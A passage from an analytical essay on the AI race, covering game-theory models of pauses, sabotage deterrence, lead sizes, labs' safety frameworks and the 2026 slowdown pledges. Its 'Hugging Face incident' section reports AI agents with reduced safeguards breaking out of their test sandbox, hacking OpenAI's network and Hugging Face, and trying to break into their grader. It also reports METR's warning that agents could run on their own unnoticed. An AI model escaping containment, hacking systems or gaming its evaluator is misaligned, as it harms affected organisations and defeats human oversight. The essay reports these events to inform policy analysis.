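| 10 times | Safe Harmony | Safe Harmony |

A clear leader pauses in every row because it will probably win anyway. The follower's choice is harder. It sprints past a paused leader if

C < (W/0.15) × (1 − exp(−0.15/σ)) × P − 1

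where P is the leader's chance of winning when both countries do the same thing, and exp(x) is 2.718 to the power x. A leader that is 0.3 ahead has a P of 95 percent, so the follower sprints if it thinks losing control would be less than about 3.9 times as bad as winning would be good. By sprinting, it raises its own chance of winning from 5 to 18 percent. If the loser could still expect 30 percent of the benefits, the threshold would fall to about 2.5. A promise to share the benefits of AI might therefore do more to hold back a follower than a longer lead would.

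In this model, the leader's pause makes the world much safer even when the follower sprints. The follower has an 18 percent chance of winning and then a 15 percent chance of losing control, for a combined chance of less than 3 percent, compared with 15 percent if both race. This is because a leader that "pauses" in the model keeps moving towards superintelligence and usually still gets there first. Irving's pause, by contrast, is a halt to training, and a company that halted for long enough would certainly lose its lead.

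*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* concludes that a moratorium is becoming more plausible because people increasingly see losing control of AI as terrible. It cites open letters, opinion polls and the safety institutes that governments founded in 2023 and 2024. But the countries in its model act on their leaders' beliefs, and in September 2026 Donald Trump called the danger a hoax. In the model, two nearly equal countries race if both think losing control would be less than 1.6 times as bad as winning would be good.

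### Whether both countries would rather stop

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) start from two beliefs held by people who want America to race. These people think superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and act to survive. Katzke and Futerman argue that anyone who holds both beliefs should expect a race to be disastrous, for three reasons.

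The first risk is war. A superintelligence that could defeat any army might also be able to disable an enemy's nuclear weapons. China or Russia would then have reason to attack American data centres and chip factories before the project was finished, perhaps gambling that a limited strike would not start a nuclear war. Secrecy doesn't solve the problem. If spies can steal the research, the rival keeps pace and the leader gains nothing by racing. If they can't, the rival has a stronger reason to attack. Armstrong and colleagues found that a large lead lets the leader be careful, but on this argument it also frightens the follower into using force.

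The second reason is loss of control. AI would have to improve extremely fast to create an advantage that nobody else could match in time, which would leave developers very little time to make it safe. The third is that a few people would control a machine stronger than every army, including their own country's, so an American project meant to protect democracy from China could end it at home.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two countries face what game theorists call a trust dilemma. They illustrate it with these payoffs, in which a higher number is better for the country making the choice:

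| | The other country holds back | The other country races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 10 | 0 |
| Race | 2 | 1 |

In a prisoner's dilemma, racing is better whatever the other side does. Here it is better only if the other side races. A country that thinks there is a probability p that its rival will hold back should hold back too if

10p > 2p + (1 − p)

This is true whenever p is above 1 in 9. If mutual restraint were worth 3 instead of 10, p would have to be above 1 in 2. Inspections therefore don't have to be perfect if both countries see the race as very dangerous.

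The argument's weakness is that its payoffs are assumptions. A government confident of controlling its superintelligence might put the value of racing alone at 12, making the game a prisoner's dilemma again. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, agree with Katzke and Futerman that mutual restraint is rational for each side. Lee, a former president of the Korean university KAIST, describes a prisoner's dilemma in *Why the U.S. and China can't hit the brakes on AI*, in which both countries fear catastrophe but neither trusts the other enough to slow down first. He still sees room for an agreement, because the Chinese government fears that uncontrolled AI could cause disorder at home.

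It may not matter very much who is right about this. The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, gives both countries prisoner's-dilemma payoffs. Mutual restraint is worth 2.5 to each, racing in secret while the other holds back is worth 3.2, and an open race is worth 1. A country that is caught cheating ends up in the open race. Cheating then stops being worthwhile once the chance of getting caught in time reaches 32 percent, because

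3.2 − (0.32 × 2.2) ≈ 2.5

So an agreement could work with quite weak inspections even if both countries would like to cheat.

The harder problem in Gan's model is that a pause becomes more difficult to enforce over time. Companies keep buying chips during the pause, so a country that starts cheating in the second year catches up faster than one that starts in the first. Inspectors then have less time to notice, and inspections have to become more intensive and expensive. In his main example, a planned three-year pause stops being worth the expense after about 19 months. If inspections were half as expensive, the pause would last almost 32 months, and if they were twice as expensive, it could never begin. Gan chose these inputs for illustration, so the exact dates mean little, but the results suggest that cheaper inspection technology could be very valuable. Limiting the growth of computing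 power during a pause would also help.

### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) is by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang, who founded the data company Scale AI. They expect that if one state makes an aggressive bid to dominate the others through AI, its rivals will sabotage the project with cyberattacks or, in the extreme case, by bombing its data centres. They call this system of deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, and model it on the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They think AI projects are so easy to sabotage that the leading AI powers already deter each other in this way.

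The scheme is attractive because it doesn't require the two sides to trust each other. The scheme is also a serious problem for the plan to win a decisive democratic lead, since China would try to prevent the lead from becoming decisive. A country that expected this might prefer to negotiate.

But deterrence requires both sides to know what will provoke an attack. A bid for superintelligence is harder to recognize than a nuclear strike, because from outside it may look like a company training its next product. A rival that has to guess might attack a harmless project or miss a dangerous one. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites critics including David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who has argued that MAIM would have to change to meet the conditions for deterrence.

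Sabotage might also achieve too little. A company that lost one data centre could carry on in another, and it would need fewer chips as methods improved. Gan notes that *Against racing to AGI* raised a similar worry, that technological advances could make this kind of deterrence temporary.

The threat may not be believable either. A government that bombed another nuclear power's data centres would risk a war that could kill millions, to prevent a danger that its own experts might disagree about. Cyberattacks are a more believable threat, but they probably do less lasting damage. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* warns that a race would by itself make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to end in war. A policy of attacking data centres would add another way for a war to start.

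MAIM therefore gives a good reason to doubt that a country could build a decisive lead without rivals interfering, but threats of sabotage are a poor substitute for agreed limits and inspections.

### What the models leave out

The models that calculate a chance of disaster assume that developers know how to make AI safer. In *Racing to the Precipice* a team can choose complete safety, and in the two-country game a pause guarantees it. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right that nobody knows how to align a superintelligence, a leader could give up its whole lead and still cause a disaster.

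None of these models gives one developer better judgement or values than another, so they can't test whether it helps to have a careful company in the lead. They also treat each company or country as a single actor with fixed aims, but Anthropic's managers have to satisfy investors and keep their researchers, and American policy can change with an election. Most of the models also assume that everyone agrees about how dangerous AI is, but disagreement about this may be the main reason the race continues.

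In the simpler models, developers decide only once, so they can't learn from a frightening accident or see a rival keep a promise. Real developers can do both, which might make cooperation easier than the models predict. A company that breaks its word today may need its rivals' trust next year.

Perhaps the most important simplification is that the race ends when somebody wins. Gan tested this with an example in which a race between the two countries leads to catastrophe 80 percent of the time. If both pause for two years and work on safety, the risk falls to 7 percent, provided that the first country to finish can somehow protect the world from the other's AI. If it can't, the risk is 79 percent, because the second country goes on to build a dangerous AI. Plan C depends on the same kind of protection.

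### How large the leads are

Plan C depends on the lead over the nearest developer that won't stop. If only one American company pauses, that developer is probably another American company, and the gap is short. OpenAI took a few months to come close to Claude Mythos in hacking, though the gap might be shorter or longer in other skills.

If all the leading American companies paused together, the nearest follower would probably be Chinese. ChinaTalk estimated in December 2026 that China was six to seven months behind. Many of the strongest open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, come from Chinese developers, so the same figure is a rough guide to how far open models trail closed ones. This gap is particularly important because once a dangerous model can be downloaded, the careful companies have thousands of rivals instead of a few.

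Other measures make Chinese models look closer. Lee cites Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, which put the best American model only 2.7 percent ahead of the best Chinese one in March 2026. But a small difference in performance can take months to make up. The figure also predates the drastic speed-up that Amodei describes, and it can't include models that companies had not yet released.

America's advantage in computing power is much larger. The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026) puts the US share of the world's AI computing capacity at about 75 percent, China's at 15 percent and the European Union's at 5 percent. Its figure for China is three times Hyams's. The figure depends on which chips one counts, but on either estimate the United States has several times as much computing power as China. Anthropic also says that democracies have a substantial lead, though it has an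 interest in the export controls that protect that lead.

The United States' large advantage in chips produces a lead of only about half a year, partly because Chinese companies learn from American models and partly because extra chips bring diminishing returns. Gan assumes that a developer needs four times as much computing power for research to progress twice as fast. On that assumption, five times as much computing power would make American research only about 2.2 times as fast.

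### How much safety work a lead buys

Suppose a careful company is six months ahead when it stops making its models more capable and puts everyone to work on safety. If its nearest rival keeps going at the same speed, the company has six months. But the rival may be speeding up, because its own models are doing more of its research. The time available is

(L − k) / g

where L is the lead in months, k is the number of months of work that leaked results save the rival, and g is how many times faster than before the rival is now working.

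| What the rival does | Time for safety work |
|---|---|
| Keeps its present speed | 6 months |
| Doubles its speed | 3 months |
| Doubles its speed and gets leaked results worth 2 months | 2 months |
| Triples its speed and gets leaked results worth 2 months | 1.3 months |
| Steals the leader's model | None |

A doubling of speed is quite possible, since the independent evaluator METR estimates that Anthropic's own progress on some tasks has roughly doubled. Faster research can also help the leader before the leader stops. If the leader works at double speed for six months while its rival doesn't, its lead grows from six months of work at the rival's original speed to 12. Even if the rival then doubles its speed too, it needs six months to catch up after the leader stops. Plan C therefore looks much better if the leader speeds up first and keeps its methods secret.

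Copying affects a lead in two different ways. A leak at the moment of the pause shortens it, as the table shows. But a rival that usually depends on copying the leader will slow down once there is nothing new to copy. Gan derives a simple formula for this. If u is the ratio of the rival's progress from copying to its progress from its own research, a lead of L months lasts for

L × (1 + u) × ln(1 + u) / u

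where ln is the natural logarithm. A rival that gets four fifths of its progress from copying has a u of 4, so a six-month lead lasts about 12 months. In Gan's fuller model, which includes the growth of computing power, the same lead lasts 12 months against a rival that mostly copies, 6 months against one that keeps pace by its own research, and 4.4 months against one with as much computing power as the leader.

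These results suggest that a six-month lead over China could last longer than one over another American company. They also show the value of good security. In the same model, halving the rate at which the follower absorbs the leader's advances adds almost three months to the 12, about twice as much as slowing the follower's own research by a quarter.

Plan C saves the pause for the last moment, but in Gan's model, slowing down late can increase the risk of catastrophe. If the leader spends its 12 months early, just as AI becomes able to automate machine learning engineering, the risk falls from 80 to 29 percent. If it instead follows a rule that slows it down whenever the danger gets too high, the risk rises to 97 percent, because most of the slowing comes late and lets a less careful rival catch up when both have extremely powerful AI. These figures again assume that the first finisher can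 protect everyone. Gan also assumes that a month of safety research is equally useful at any time, and Alexander could reply that it is most productive at the end, when the best AI systems can help.

Whether three months would be enough depends on how hard alignment is. Even if copies of an AI did most of the research, as Alexander imagines, they would have to wait for their experiments to finish. If each experiment required a three-week training run and depended on the result of the one before, there would be time for only four. Three months could be enough to fix known faults in a model, test it thoroughly and monitor it better, but it is very little time to discover how to control something smarter than its makers.

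Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the forecasting group AI Futures Project, thinks alignment is probably solvable "but not in three months", according to a summary of his view by Luisa Rodriguez and Elizabeth Cox. His group would prefer that the United States and China agree to pause from 2035 to 2040, and for longer if alignment remains unsolved. A five-year pause would last 20 times as long as the three months that a six-month lead provides against a rival that has doubled its speed.

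## What companies founded to build AI safely have done

OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI all began partly because their founders distrusted people already building advanced AI. The founders thought a more careful company would make the technology safer, so their companies' later actions are the most direct test of the build-first argument.

### From DeepMind to Safe Superintelligence

Demis Hassabis and two colleagues founded DeepMind in 2010, and Google bought it in 2014. DeepMind's success was probably one of the main reasons for OpenAI's founding, according to Tom's Hardware. Musk gave a more personal reason when he testified in his lawsuit against OpenAI. According to Invezz's *Verdict delivered, cracks exposed* (2026), he said he had once asked Google co-founder Larry Page what would happen if AI wiped out humanity, and that Page thought this would be fine as long as AI survived.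 We have only Musk's side of that conversation, but he did fear DeepMind. In February 2016 he wrote to a colleague that it was causing him "extreme mental stress", in an email collected in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*.

OpenAI's other founders soon had the same fear about Musk. By the summer of 2017 they all agreed that the non-profit needed a profit-making arm to pay for computing power. Musk then demanded most of the shares, absolute control and the job of chief executive, according to a timeline that OpenAI (2024) published during the lawsuit. DW reported that Sam Altman testified Musk had at first wanted 90 percent. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, told Musk that if they were afraid of Hassabis becoming a dictator through AI, they shouldn't create a company that would let Musk become one. Musk left the board in February 2018. He started xAI in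 March 2023, the same month he signed an open letter asking developers to pause the training of stronger models for six months.

Dario Amodei and several colleagues had already left OpenAI to found Anthropic. When Sutskever left in May 2024, OpenAI disbanded the Superalignment team he had led with Jan Leike, which was supposed to work out how to control superintelligence. Leike said the team had not received the computing power OpenAI had promised because the company was concentrating on new products, according to The Hindu's *ChapGPT-maker OpenAI partners with AI Safety Institute*. Leike joined Anthropic, and Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence, which planned to release nothing until it had built a safe superintelligence. That plan spares the company the pressure to launch products but gives rivals very little to imitate.

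*La paradoja de frenar la IA*, a column in El Espectador, argues that these people all stayed in the AI race and only changed companies.

### What each new company did to the race

Musk's lawsuit made public an unusually good record of how OpenAI and DeepMind reacted to each other. On the morning of OpenAI's launch in December 2015, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make enormous counteroffers to everyone at OpenAI. OpenAI raised the founding team's salaries by $100,000 the next day. Two months later, Musk wrote that OpenAI had to hire the best people in the world or "get whipped by Deepmind".

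In July 2017 Sutskever listed what OpenAI needed to build safe general AI, including the best results in the field every year, about eight times as many processors as it had, and an "overwhelming hardware advantage". These goals were compatible with the company's mission, because if the future depends on a careful group being in front, that group has a reason to want everything that helps it win.

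In January 2016, someone whose name is redacted in the archive told Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, that giving AI research away "may increase the risk to the world" and sent him an essay by Scott Alexander on the subject. Ilya Sutskever, another founder, replied that OpenAI could share less as it got closer to general AI, and that openness was useful for recruitment in the meantime.

The clearest case of one company speeding up another is OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Google had developed a capable chatbot by 2021 but kept it from the public. It announced a competitor about ten weeks after ChatGPT came out. OpenAI therefore led Google to release a chatbot sooner, but we can't infer from this how much sooner anyone will build superintelligence.

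Anthropic's decision to delay releasing its first Claude model can support either side. The company finished the model in the spring of 2022 but held it back, and ChatGPT appeared about half a year later. A defender of building first could say that the delay achieved little because another company soon released a chatbot anyway. A critic could say that it delayed the chatbot race by months and that more companies should have done the same.

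OpenAI also did valuable safety research. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind developed a method in which people compare pairs of a system's attempts at a task, and the system learns to produce the kind they prefer. The method later made language models much better at following instructions and less likely to produce toxic text. It also turned them into products that hundreds of millions of people wanted, which brought in money to build stronger models.

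Musk and Altman got one thing they wanted: Google does not control AI alone, and several companies now compete at the frontier. But OpenAI helped prevent a monopoly by creating a race, a danger that Amodei was worrying about by 2017.

In May 2026, after three weeks of testimony, a jury took two hours to reject Musk's claims against OpenAI because he had brought them too late. It did not rule on whether OpenAI had betrayed its founding purpose (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*).

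### Safety frameworks and how they spread

The best evidence that a careful company can improve its rivals is the spread of written safety frameworks. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of if-then rules, in September 2023. For example, if a model could give serious help to someone trying to make a biological weapon, Anthropic would need stronger protection against misuse and theft before releasing it. In 2025 Anthropic applied those protections to Claude Opus 4 because it couldn't rule out that the model could give such help.

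Anthropic describes its own policy as the first of its kind. OpenAI published a similar framework three months after Anthropic, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. According to Anthropic, more than 16 companies had promised to follow safety and security plans by the Paris AI summit of February 2025.

Anthropic shares the credit for these frameworks with others. METR, the evaluator that later studied Anthropic's speed, had helped develop the idea and was promoting it to every developer. The British government also asked companies to publish safety policies before its summit in November 2023. Some frameworks would probably have appeared without Anthropic, though perhaps later and with less in them. But a competitor's working example must have made it harder for other companies to argue that such rules were impractical.

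Holden Karnofsky, who later joined Anthropic, defended the frameworks' roughness in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* (2024). He argued that a mature science of AI risk could take decades, so companies should publish early versions and keep revising them, much as they do with software. This approach is sensible when the revisions fix mistakes, but it also lets a company loosen a rule that has become inconvenient and call the change an improvement.

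In June 2025, Amodei argued that companies might stop disclosing their safety practices as their models became more powerful, so the law might have to require disclosure, according to CNA's *Anthropic CEO says proposed 10-year ban on state AI regulation 'too blunt'*. California passed such a law, SB 53, that September, with Anthropic's support. It requires the largest frontier developers to publish and follow a safety framework and to report serious incidents to the state, and it bars them from punishing employees who warn of catastrophic risks.

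SB 53 made previously voluntary safety frameworks mandatory, but it mostly lets companies decide how strict to make them. Anthropic wrote a separate document to comply with the law, in addition to its existing policy. Zvi takes this as proof that a company will write one framework for the law and another "for real" if it needs to.

### Two promises to stop

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with another project and start helping it if that project shared OpenAI's values, cared about safety, and came close to building general AI first. The charter suggests that this might apply when the other project has a better than even chance of success within two years.

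OpenAI has never acted on its promise to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival that was close to building AGI first, and to help it instead. It could say that no rival has met the conditions, and outsiders can't prove otherwise, because OpenAI decides whose values are good enough and who is close. Anthropic is the obvious candidate, but its founders left OpenAI because they had lost faith in its leaders, and the two companies now compete for the same customers and investors. OpenAI was least likely to keep the promise in the situation it was written for, when a trustworthy rival was winning and a great deal of money depended on the result.

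In 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle, whatever its competitors were doing. It dropped that commitment in version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from February 2026. Anthropic now says it would delay a dangerous model if it had a significant lead, but it does not promise to stop while rivals are close behind. Its co-founder Jared Kaplan told Time that stopping alone while competitors raced ahead would not help anyone.

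The new policy fits the build-first argument better than the old one did, since under that argument a careful company loses its influence if it falls behind. But American frontier labs are rarely more than a few months apart, so a promise that depends on a significant lead may never apply. The old promise was valuable because it would have applied even when stopping hurt the company. It might also have given rivals some reason to believe Anthropic would stop, which any agreement to pause together would need.

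In 2022 Anthropic held back its first model to avoid speeding up the AI race. In March 2024 it released Claude 3 and advertised that the largest version beat GPT-4 on most standard tests, and by 2026 it was one of the two leading developers. Amodei says that "our track record validates the overall strategy", and that Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead to follow its mission. Zvi agrees that it sometimes does the right thing at its own expense, but says it doesn't always.

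### The Hugging Face incident

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI tested how well several of its models could hack. It reduced their usual safeguards for the test and relied on technical barriers to keep them off the internet. The models found flaws in systems they shared and exploited those flaws to get online. They then broke into parts of OpenAI's research network and into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for developers. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of this to a research model OpenAI had never released.

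OpenAI allowed three outside researchers to spend a total of six days on its premises investigating a hack by AI agents that had lasted several days. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, report that some agents sacrificed themselves to help the group and some tried to break into the program that was grading their work. OpenAI published its own findings the same day, though Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, noted that it still hadn't disclosed everything.

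There had been some warning of the danger. METR had studied unreleased models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI that spring, and its *Progress Report* (2026) concluded that agents working inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start running on their own without anyone knowing.

The incident counts against the second premise of the build-first argument, that some developers' care makes AI safer. Altman had wanted safety to be "a first-class requirement" at OpenAI, yet OpenAI lost control of its agents more seriously than any other developer is known to have. In its defence, careful companies have to test for dangerous abilities, and OpenAI let independent investigators in when it could have tried to handle the matter quietly. But the main model involved was not available to the public, and withholding a model does much less to prevent harm by the model itself than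 to prevent misuse by customers.

### Amodei's first essay and the evaluators

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September 2026, four days after Jacob Coxon's resignation. He wrote that he had changed his mind about speed because AI had begun to accelerate its own development and because of the Hugging Face incident. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm might be able to take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He wrote that smaller incidents had happened elsewhere, including at Anthropic, and that every company should behave as if the Hugging Face incident had been its own.

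He proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators lasting access to its offices, systems and training methods, much like an employee's. Bank supervisors sometimes work inside banks in the same way.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of AI progress, with government help where competition law stands in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, starting with something modest such as a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons, and perhaps ending with a full pause.

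Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else, and Altman promised the same that day. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Musk, who also supported the essay, later said that research was unlikely to slow down but that companies could keep new abilities from the public. The Hugging Face incident is a good reason to think that keeping them from the public would not be enough.

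Altman's promise is the best recent example of a race to the top, because he made it within hours, in direct response to a rival. In November OpenAI signed agreements with four respected groups: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo is placing six people inside OpenAI for four months to find out whether models could secretly work against the company and whether OpenAI would notice.

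But the agreements are narrower than the promise. As Zvi explains in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the evaluators get the materials that each assessment needs, which is less than an employee can see. OpenAI can't remove a finding just because it is unflattering, but it can remove confidential evidence for it. Apollo can't publish what it learns only by talking to staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it, though Apollo may tell readers when OpenAI has refused. Without Anthropic's example, OpenAI might have allowed none of this, though it was also under pressure from the public and, after the White House accord, from the government.

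### How fast Anthropic was moving

While Amodei was calling for slower development of frontier AI, METR researchers were inside Anthropic measuring how fast it was improving its models. From 12 August to 29 October they studied internal test results, computing budgets and unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 key employees. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on tasks with clear goals. The true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

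The main evidence was that a score combining many tests of ability had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power wasn't the cause, and attributed roughly 80 percent of the current acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its research, which people still directed. Employees estimated that the newest model made them about 12 times as productive, but METR gave this little weight because the estimates came from quick, informal polls and one person's gain doesn't speed up the whole company by as much.

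METR's estimate could be too high, because the score relies on tasks that are easy to mark, where AI tends to improve fastest, and because progress in the earlier period may have been unusually slow. It could also be too low for the coming year, because METR found no obstacle likely to stop further acceleration within 12 months. METR wasn't confident about that, since its view of the possible obstacles changed several times as it learned more.

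Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic had the right to black out confidential material and removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who leads much of its safety work, accepted that this made the report harder to check. But in a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would give other developers a "roadmap". He is probably right, but an awkward result of the build-first strategy is that the public now has to trust a company to judge which facts about its own dangerous research are safe to share.

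Anthropic's own reports have not always deserved that trust. In May 2026, METR (2026) found that the company's February risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a small staff survey. In November, METR found that the public August risk report understated how fast Anthropic was accelerating AI development, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. We know about both problems because Anthropic let METR check its reports.

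Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for dramatic acceleration of AI research. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes a comment by Ajeya Cotra of METR, who thought Anthropic had already crossed it. Five days after METR's report, Anthropic announced in a securities filing that it had met the threshold, though it based this on what it expected from future models.

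### The second essay and what Anthropic did alone

On 30 November Amodei published a second essay, proposing five principles for a law covering companies at or near the frontier. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) describes the principles and Anthropic's own measures in full.

| Principle | What the law would require | What Anthropic does now |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Assess risks before training a new frontier model, using it internally or releasing it, and publish serious incidents | Publishes risk reports |
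| Testing and audits | Let a government agency or approved testers examine models, with power to block training, internal use or release | Lets outsiders test its models |
| Embedded evaluators | Give independent evaluators access much like an employee's | Has begun working with evaluators |
| Speed limit on self-improvement | Wait about 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to improve the next one | Is trying out a 14-day wait |
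| Pacing | Meet safety and security standards that rise with a model's abilities, or stop training and deployment | Has delayed its next model |

Amodei wants these rules to be a minimum that American states can exceed, and he wants companies that obey them to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness.

Anthropic delayed the start of pretraining for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve alignment and protect the model from theft. It will wait longer if the work isn't good enough by then. It has moved dozens of technical employees to safety and related work, mostly from the teams that make models more capable or run them, and is moving more than 100 others. Smaller research projects continue. Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models until it gets better at spotting misuse, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With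 A Press Office* (2026).

Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race this close, but it looks smaller beside METR's estimate that Anthropic is progressing at twice its earlier speed. At that rate, Anthropic does in one year what would have taken 24 months at its earlier speed. If it stopped all research for six weeks, it would still make about 21 months' worth of progress. The delay affects only one part of its research, so the real loss should be smaller.

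The waiting period could matter more, because it directly interrupts the process in which each model speeds up work on the next. Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. With a 14-day wait, a model finished in mid-July could have started helping with its successors by the end of that month, but with a 90-day wait it could not have helped until mid-October, when at least one successor was already complete. The rule Amodei wants for everyone would therefore slow Anthropic far more than the one it has adopted alone. This fits both his view that companies can do only so much by themselves and the suspicion that they will do only what requires little sacrifice.

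### Whether anything slowed down

Critics immediately noticed that the companies were still launching models. TechRadar's *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance* pointed out that when Amodei's first essay appeared, none of its supporters had named a model that would arrive later because of it. Two days after agreeing with Amodei, Musk announced a schedule for four new versions of his Grok model. Google released four versions of Gemini 4 between mid-October and 18 November. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 that month, less than four weeks before announcing its delay.

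Anthropic and OpenAI reply that they promised to moderate the pace of their work and never promised to stop it, according to *Страх от загуба на контрол*, an article on a Bulgarian news site. This fairly describes what Amodei wrote, but it also makes the promise hard to break, because almost any pace is slower than some other pace. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, told ChinaTalk that nobody can measure the frontier, though he still preferred pacing to a pause.

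Launch dates are a poor measure of how fast a company is developing AI. A model that goes on sale in November finished training earlier, and METR found that Anthropic's recent acceleration came from models it hadn't released. A company could make rapid progress for a year without launching anything, or keep launching models it had already trained while training nothing new. The January start date is a better test because it is a specific commitment about training that embedded evaluators could confirm.

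Some critics think a slowdown benefits the companies financially. Anthropic went public in November, after warning investors that it would have to balance safety against its commercial interests. Maya Mikhailov, who runs a business AI company, said in PYMNTS's *Experts Say Potential Frontier AI Slowdown Won’t Slow Adoption* that training frontier models costs billions while most business customers don't use the ones that already exist. Selling existing models for longer would be more profitable, and new rules could also hurt cheaper Chinese and open-weight competitors. If she is right, we can't infer much from the six-week delay about what Anthropic would do if caution were expensive. Its shares rose 5 percent on the day of the announcement, though other news could have caused the rise.

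Going public could make it harder for Anthropic to delay in the future. Before November, Amodei had to persuade a limited number of investors who had chosen a company with an unusual mission. He now also answers to shareholders who can sell immediately if a rival pulls ahead. The strongest evidence about Anthropic's character will be what it does when a long delay would clearly lose it money.

Other objections concern the proposed law. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, complained that Amodei had thought hard about how to control AI but not at all about how to control the officials who could shut it down. *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, a column in The New Indian Express, argued that nobody can enforce a speed limit on self-improvement, because a data centre training its successor looks the same from outside as one answering questions about recipes. Evaluators inside the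 building could tell the difference, so this is a weaker objection to an American law than to a treaty with China. Other opponents think a speed limit doesn't go far enough. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reported that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to ban AI that people can't control.

### What would have happened without them

Whether founding Anthropic made AI safer depends on what would have happened if Amodei and his colleagues had stayed at OpenAI or left the field. If they had stayed, they might have made OpenAI more careful, or they might have lost every argument there while helping it build stronger models. Either way, OpenAI would have had one fewer rival to chase, but Google might have become a stronger one.

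Evidence that these companies have influenced competitors' safety practices is easier to find than evidence that they have sped up competitors' work. OpenAI announces the change when it copies a safety practice, but it has no reason to tell anyone when it trains a model three months earlier because of Claude. Its managers may not even know how much a competitor affected their decision. A list of public events will therefore tend to favor the build-first argument, though it will also leave out accidents that proper testing prevented, which biases it the other way.

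Timing helps a little in judging Anthropic's influence. Altman's promise followed Anthropic's by hours, so the connection is hard to doubt. Safety frameworks spread over many months while governments were asking for them, so Anthropic's share of the credit is less certain. On the effects of competition, emails from Musk's lawsuit show that fear of DeepMind affected OpenAI's hiring, pay and hardware plans. Nobody has published a similar record of how OpenAI and Google reacted to Anthropic. If a court or Congress obtained one, it could show how often those companies bought more chips or brought training forward because of Claude.

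Anthropic's delay is a small test of whether a race to the top can spread delays as well as safety practices. It resembles the first stage of Geoffrey Irving's conditional pause, except that Anthropic didn't present it as an offer to its rivals. If another leading company delays a training run in the next few months and cites Anthropic's example as a reason, that will be the first good evidence that delays can spread this way.

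## The atomic bomb as a precedent

In 2015 Sam Altman proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI", named after the American programme that built the first atomic bombs. Critics of building advanced AI first cite the same programme as a warning. Several of its physicists dreaded the bomb but helped to build it because they expected Nazi Germany to have one, which is much how a careful AI company reasons. Historians now know what Germany was actually doing, but nobody can yet say the same about rivals in the AI race.

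### The fear of a German bomb

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Germany, thought of the nuclear chain reaction in London in 1933. If a neutron could split an atom and release two more neutrons, those could split two more atoms, and so on until a lump of metal exploded. He kept the idea secret because he saw that it might lead to a bomb. In December 1938 the German chemist Otto Hahn discovered that neutrons split uranium, and other physicists soon worked out that this could produce a chain reaction.

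Szilard tried to keep nuclear research secret before he joined the race to build the bomb. The philosopher Toby Ord (2022) describes this attempt in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, a study meant partly for people who work on AI. In March 1939 Szilard met Edward Teller and Enrico Fermi in New York to decide whether to publish their results. Fermi wanted to publish but accepted the majority's decision not to. A team in Paris published anyway, and by the end of April the German war office had a secret nuclear project. Szilard later persuaded Fermi to withhold his finding that graphite worked well in a reactor. German physicists had measured graphite wrongly, so they relied on heavy water from a plant in Norway, which the Allies repeatedly sabotaged. But Soviet physicists published the correct result for graphite in 1940 and the Germans seem to have missed it, so Szilard's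 secrecy may have made little difference.

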